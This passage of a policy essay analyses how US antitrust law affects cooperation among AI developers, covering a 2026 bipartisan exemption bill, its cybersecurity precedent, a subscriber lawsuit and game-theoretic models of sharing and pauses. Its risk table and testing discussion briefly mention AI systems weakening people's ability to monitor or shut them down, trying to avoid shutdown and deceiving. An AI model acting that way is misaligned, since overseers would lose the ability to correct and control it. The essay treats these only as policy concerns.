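Companies can still hesitate to cooperate in legal ways because they fear breaking antitrust law. Before their 2014 statement on cybersecurity, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission found that some companies were hesitating to exchange threat information because lawyers had warned them about antitrust. Officials have also given AI companies some reason for caution. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's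 antitrust division, said he wanted to be sure that AI companies weren't "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration". Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that in September a senior US official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them.

Antitrust law is probably a major obstacle to coordinated delay and a smaller one to joint responses and to tests of unreleased models. It does little to explain why developers don't publish more. Better evidence that the law is an obstacle would be a case in which a developer asked the government to approve a specific exchange and dropped the plan when it got no answer.

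### Waiting for permission

A developer that doubts whether a plan is legal can ask the antitrust agencies first, but business reviews and advisory opinions often take months. The value of asking depends on how long the developer expects the race to last. The table shows the chance that the race would end before legal protection arrived, assuming a constant hazard rate.

| Time until protection arrives | Expected timeline of 1 year | 3 years | 10 years |
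|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 2% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| 3 months | 22% | 8% | 2% |
| 6 months | 39% | 15% | 5% |
| 20 months | 81% | 43% | 15% |

The last row is the time between the agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity and the law that gave companies firmer protection. A developer that expected the race to last ten years could reasonably wait that long to start a research venture that would then run for years, but one that expected it to last only a year would probably never use the protection.

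Slow clearance also does harm before the race ends. At the pace METR measured in November 2026, the length of tasks that models can complete roughly triples in six months. If developers asked for clearance to exchange tests of one model, they might replace that model before the answer arrived. They would do better to ask about a standing procedure that also covered future models, and to ask before they urgently needed it.

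The government can answer requests faster than it usually does. In March 2020, the Justice Department and the FTC promised to answer requests about Covid-19 projects within seven days of receiving the necessary information. At that speed, even a developer with an expected timeline of one year would lose little time by asking. Officials would find a safety exchange harder to judge than a plan to distribute masks, but much of the usual delay comes from staffing and priorities.

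A short timeline also makes the threat of a lawsuit less of a deterrent. Suppose an antitrust case takes four years to reach judgment. A developer with an expected timeline of ten years sees a 67 percent chance that the race will still be on by then, while one with an expected timeline of one year sees a 2 percent chance. If the second developer thought the prize for winning would be far larger than any damages, it might share safety research or agree to a pause without waiting for permission. It might also fix prices for the same reason, so officials who believed in short timelines would have reason to enforce the law more strictly as well as act faster.

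## The 2026 dispute over an antitrust exemption

A developer that expects the race to end soon can't wait years for courts to decide how it may work with its rivals, but Congress could settle the question in advance. On 23 July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides, also from opposite parties, introduced the House version (2026), which went to the Judiciary Committee. The bill would exempt from antitrust law both sharing information about certain AI risks and agreeing to delay AI systems because of those risks.

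### What the bill covers

Companies could use the exemption for six kinds of risk. The examples on the right are invented.

| Covered risk | Cooperation it might protect |
|---|---|
| China, Russia, North Korea or Iran steals, copies or builds AI in a way that seriously threatens national security | Comparing signs that an account is copying a model |
| AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon | Testing each other's models for help with dangerous viruses |
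| AI disrupts critical infrastructure badly enough to affect security or public health | Warning others about an agent that attacked a power company |
| AI substantially weakens people's ability to monitor, control or shut it down | Sharing a method for detecting deception |
| AI improves itself or other AI, creating a substantial risk of any of the above | Delaying a model that can automate AI research |
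| Outsiders get into an AI system, creating a substantial risk of any of the above or helping one of the four countries | Reporting a stolen model |

The fourth risk would cover a lot of safety research, but some would still fall outside the list. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they checked whether the models would help with biological weapons or try to avoid shutdown, which are both on the list. They also tested for flattery and made-up facts, which mostly fall outside it. The exemption applies only if no more than an "insubstantial part" of an action has some other purpose, so a cautious lawyer might tell the companies to run two separate exercises.

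Companies that only share information would not have to notify anyone or sign a contract, so a researcher who found a flaw could call a rival the same day. The older statute on joint research makes that difficult. Companies could also lend each other software, hardware, data and staff. The company receiving the help would have to use it for security and keep reasonable internal controls against other uses.

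Companies that want to delay a model would first have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the delay. They would not need the department's approval, and because the bill sets no waiting period, they could stop training the same day. The bill also sets no maximum length for the delay.

If somebody sued, the companies would have to prove that they had more likely than not acted in good faith and solely to address a covered risk. This could be difficult even in the case the sponsors stress most, stopping Chinese companies from copying developers' models, because doing so protects the developers' revenue as well as national security. And because the exemption is a defence that companies raise in court, they could still face long litigation before it helped them. The bill would therefore reduce the legal cost of cooperating but not eliminate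 it.

The sharing clause does not permit price fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts, or exchanging price and cost information. These exclusions apply only to that clause. Two companies could compare lists of suspicious accounts, but if they agreed to cut those accounts off, a court might call that a boycott. They would be safer treating the agreement as a limit on the use of AI and giving notice under the delay clause. A separate notice for each case would be too slow against attackers who can open new accounts in minutes, so the companies would probably need one notice covering a standing procedure.

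The Justice Department could also ask a court to stop a delay that met all these conditions, by showing that the delay was reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. Dangerous AI development by China is a covered risk, so an administration that opposed slowing down could argue that an American pause would let Chinese developers take the lead. The companies would therefore be much less protected from their own government than from subscribers seeking damages.

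### The cybersecurity precedent

The bill is modeled on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which let companies exchange warnings about computer attacks without fear of antitrust suits. Congress passed that act 20 months after the antitrust agencies' 2014 guidance, which had left companies uncertain. According to Just Security, the act may not have changed much about what antitrust law permitted, but it made the law far clearer.

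The sponsors' announcement, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), describes the Act as a decade-long success but gives no figures for how much sharing increased.

This precedent supports the sharing clause much better than the delay clause. Companies that exchange warnings about hackers still compete as hard as before, and the 2015 Act gave them no right to hold back products together. The Act also made clear that it did not permit companies to exchange customer lists or plans for future competition. The 2026 bill does not list either of these among its exclusions. This omission would make it easier for companies to test a rival's unreleased model, which reveals the rival's plans, but it would also make the exemption easier to abuse.

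If the new bill follows the earlier timetable, it could come too late to help in a short race. It would become law 20 months after its introduction, in March 2028, the month by which OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher.

### The attempt to use the defence bill

The sponsors also tried a faster route. Congress passes a defence policy bill every year, so members often attach other measures to it. In June 2026, Latta drafted an earlier version of the exemption as an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), the text of the House defence bill. It differed from the July bill in ways that matter a good deal for a pause:

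| | June amendment | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| What companies could do about a delay | Exchange information and help in order to coordinate one | Make an agreement to delay |
| Who would receive notice | Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission | Justice Department |
| What would end their protection | A finding by either agency of bad faith or unreasonably anticompetitive conduct | Failure to prove their purpose in court |

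A pause would have depended on the continued goodwill of two agencies under the June version, while the July version would require officials who disliked a pause to persuade a court to stop it. A developer deciding whether to give up part of its lead would find the July version much more reassuring.

The Congressional Record (2026) for 13 July lists a Senate amendment to the defence bill from Schiff and Banks, which was probably their exemption. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the legislation earlier in the year. The provision could still be dropped, because the House and Senate must agree on a single text. They had not yet done so in mid-October, when Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, compared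 the bill the full House had passed with the version from the Senate Armed Services Committee. Congress had not enacted the defence bill by early December 2026, so it gave developers no new protection.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

Meanwhile, the subscribers' September suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI had given the companies a concrete reason to worry. According to Huamani, a coordinated slowdown could harm people who pay for the companies' products. A customer whose monthly fee stays the same while the models improve more slowly gets less for the money, much as buyers of German diesel cars did.

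To win, the subscribers must prove there was an agreement. In 2007 the US Supreme Court ruled that an antitrust complaint must contain facts that suggest one, because companies in the same position often act alike without agreeing to. Executives who publicly endorse a rival's essay on the same day may simply hold the same opinion. But a promise to slow down if others do is also an invitation, and a court could treat a rival's public "yes" as acceptance.

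The subscribers would also need to show that development slowed as a result. By the end of November, OpenAI had made no concrete commitment and Anthropic had acted alone. If the companies' cooperation turns out to be weak, harm from it will be harder to show.

The Schiff-Banks bill would not have helped the companies much in this case, even if it had been law. The bill protects delays only if companies give written notice beforehand, and companies that believed they had no agreement would have had nothing to give notice of. A company that did send a notice would be admitting to an agreement. Developers that want to cooperate conditionally through public statements, without a contract, would still have to rely on the ordinary rule that companies may watch and copy each other.

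### Supporters with different aims

The bill's supporters have different reasons for backing it. They include the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute, which campaign against catastrophic risks from AI, and the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump. Google is the only leading AI developer among the named backers. Its head of government affairs said the bill would help companies share threat intelligence and work on common standards and benchmarks.

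The sponsors mostly present the exemption as a defence against China. Senator Jim Banks's office (2026) announced it as a way to combat Chinese espionage. Senator Adam Schiff's office (2026) opens its one-page summary with distillation, reporting that Anthropic caught Chinese labs using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. The summary lists only sharing and assistance as things companies could do, and refers to joint delay indirectly, in a line about notifying the Justice Department before any coordinated action.

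In 2026, Anthropic first gave its Mythos model, which had unusually strong hacking abilities, to a limited group of partners who used it to improve their defences. Just Security argues that limited releases could also postpone distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's responses. But if several companies have comparable models, a copier needs access to only one of them, so the companies would have to restrict their releases together. This case for joint delay has little to do with slowing the race, but antitrust law may treat the delay as an illegal limit on output.

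Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI made a different argument, that without the legal risk, companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent". Even people who doubt that antitrust law is the main obstacle therefore have a good reason to pass at least the sharing clause. If developers stayed silent despite the protection, outsiders would know to look for another motive.

### Officials who suspect a moat

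The companies have also asked for more than this bill. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. In business slang, a moat is whatever keeps competitors away from a profitable company. Officials who use the word, like the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, suspect that the leading developers are using safety to get protection from competition.

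The suspicion fits some uses of an exemption better than others. A pause that binds only the leaders would erode their lead by giving everybody else time to catch up. It could still hurt customers, because the leaders would save the cost of new training runs while charging the same for their old models. Joint action against distillation looks much more like a moat, since distillation is one way cheaper competitors catch up. Yet the administration promised in April to help companies coordinate against distillation, so it seems to object less to cooperation than to slowing down.

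The European Union's competition chief has argued more broadly that competition in AI reduces risk. This is plausible for faults that customers can see, because they can switch to a competitor. In Tsoy's model of companies that build products on a language model, competition generally raised spending on safety. The argument is less convincing for risks that fall on people who aren't customers, or for a contest over a large final prize. In most of the models of winner-take-all races, adding competitors made developers more reckless.

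Most antitrust specialists surveyed by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce preferred agency guidance to an exemption. Agencies can issue guidance faster than Congress can pass a law, and they can revise it as they learn how companies use it. Guidance would probably be enough for companies to exchange warnings and test released models, but not for a joint pause.

OpenAI's policy chief has said that the company needs no antitrust waiver for its safety work with Anthropic and Google. This is decent evidence that the sharing clause is less urgent than its supporters claim. It is not much evidence about the delay clause, because developers might still want an exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

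Hanley and Rao call the request for an exemption a ruse and oppose letting the companies set the pace of AI by agreement. A law that set limits for every developer would make an antitrust exemption unnecessary and would bind companies that refused to join a voluntary pause. But it would have to get through Congress and past an administration that has dismissed the case for slowing down, so it may not come in time for developers with short timelines either.

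### What changes when the legal cost falls

An exemption lowers the legal costs of cooperation, but it doesn't shrink the final prize or delay the end of the race. The earlier example of quarterly exchanges can show how much the saving is worth. In that example, a developer gets 5 per quarter when both share, 9 when it alone withholds and 3 when neither shares. Suppose legal advice and the risk of lawsuits cost each developer 1 in every quarter it shares, and that an exemption removes this cost entirely, which is more than the bill would do.

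With the legal cost, sharing is worth only 1 more per quarter than not sharing, instead of 2. A developer that withholds gains 5 immediately instead of 4, plus the value of any increase in its chance of winning the prize. The table shows how large that increase can be before the exchange breaks down, assuming a prize of 1,000 and a head start that lasts to the finish.

| Expected timeline | Limit with the legal cost | Limit with an exemption |
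|---|---|---|
| 15 months | Sharing fails even with no head start | 0.4 percentage points |
| 3 years | 0.6 points | 1.8 points |
| 7 years | 2.2 points | 5 points |

OpenAI's target for an automated researcher is roughly 15 months away. With an expected timeline that short, an antitrust exemption could determine whether developers exchange findings that barely affect the race. It could not sustain a pause if a company could improve its chance of winning by 5 percentage points by secretly continuing to train. That pause would need an expected timeline of 14 years with the legal cost, or seven years without it.

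The example probably overstates the benefit when expected timelines are short, since a developer that expects the race to end before any court rules has less reason to fear a lawsuit. But the lawyers who approve exchanges may not share their executives' timelines, and they could keep blocking calls to competitors until the law is clear.

### Cooperation an exemption could unlock

The most likely gain from an exemption is joint action against outsiders who copy or misuse models. According to the Frontier Model Forum's director, its members have avoided even discussing how to counter distillation. Just Security lists details they could usefully compare, such as where suspicious accounts connect from and how they behave. Sharing these details gives rivals almost no help in the race, and each developer benefits when others share too. Developers would want to share them on almost any expected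 timeline, so antitrust law may well be what is stopping them.

Smaller developers might benefit more from an exemption than the leaders would. No startups belong to the Forum, and startups can't easily pay for a legal review each time a researcher wants to talk to a competitor.

An exemption would also remove some of the legal risk when developers test each other's unreleased models. They would still have commercial reasons to refuse, because each would be showing a competitor its next product. The internal controls that the bill requires might make this easier to accept, but they can't make employees forget what they learned about a rival's model. Closely matched developers have the most to lose if that knowledge is used against them, so they may still prefer an outside tester.

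Short delays before release are more promising than pauses in training, mainly because everyone can see whether a model is on sale. Suppose three developers agree to give the government 90 days to examine each new model instead of the 30 that a 2026 executive order requested. If one of them launches after 40 days, the others know at once and can launch too, so it gains little by breaking the agreement. Each developer can also keep training and using its models internally during the wait, so it loses sales but little of its position in the race. The wait would therefore hardly slow the race, though it would give outsiders time to fix their defences.

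One company outside the agreement could still undermine it. SpaceXAI does not belong to the Forum, and an exemption would allow it to join a delay but not require it to. If SpaceXAI released a comparable model immediately, the other companies would lose customers and Chinese companies could copy the model.

### Cooperation that would still fail

An exemption would not lead companies to publish more safety findings, since they can already publish them, or to fund research that each hopes another will pay for. As in the spillover models, they would need an agreed budget as well as permission to share. The bill might protect such an agreement if the research dealt with a covered risk, but somebody would still have to propose it and the others would have to pay.

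The bill would not make it easier to detect whether a developer had concealed a finding. A company that discovers a flaw in its flagship model can stay silent even if the law would protect it for disclosing the flaw. Developers could agree on rules for reporting such flaws, but they would still need auditors who could find any that a company left out.

In a joint pause in training, a developer could gain a lot by cheating, and its rivals might not notice for months. The exemption would help in one respect, by letting companies write inspections and penalties into a contract without creating evidence for an antitrust suit. In the example with 15 months to go, a developer that raised its chance of winning by 5 percentage points by cheating would gain 54 at once and lose 8 in later exchanges. If inspectors caught all cheating, a penalty of 46, or about nine quarters' worth of mutual sharing,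 would deter it. If they caught only half, the penalty would have to be 100.

Better inspection could do more than a larger fine. If outside evaluators worked inside each company and could expose secret training before it raised the cheating company's chance of winning by more than 0.4 percentage points, the pause could hold on the same 15-month timeline without any penalty. The developers don't need an exemption to let evaluators in, so they could do it before Congress decides whether they may agree to a pause.
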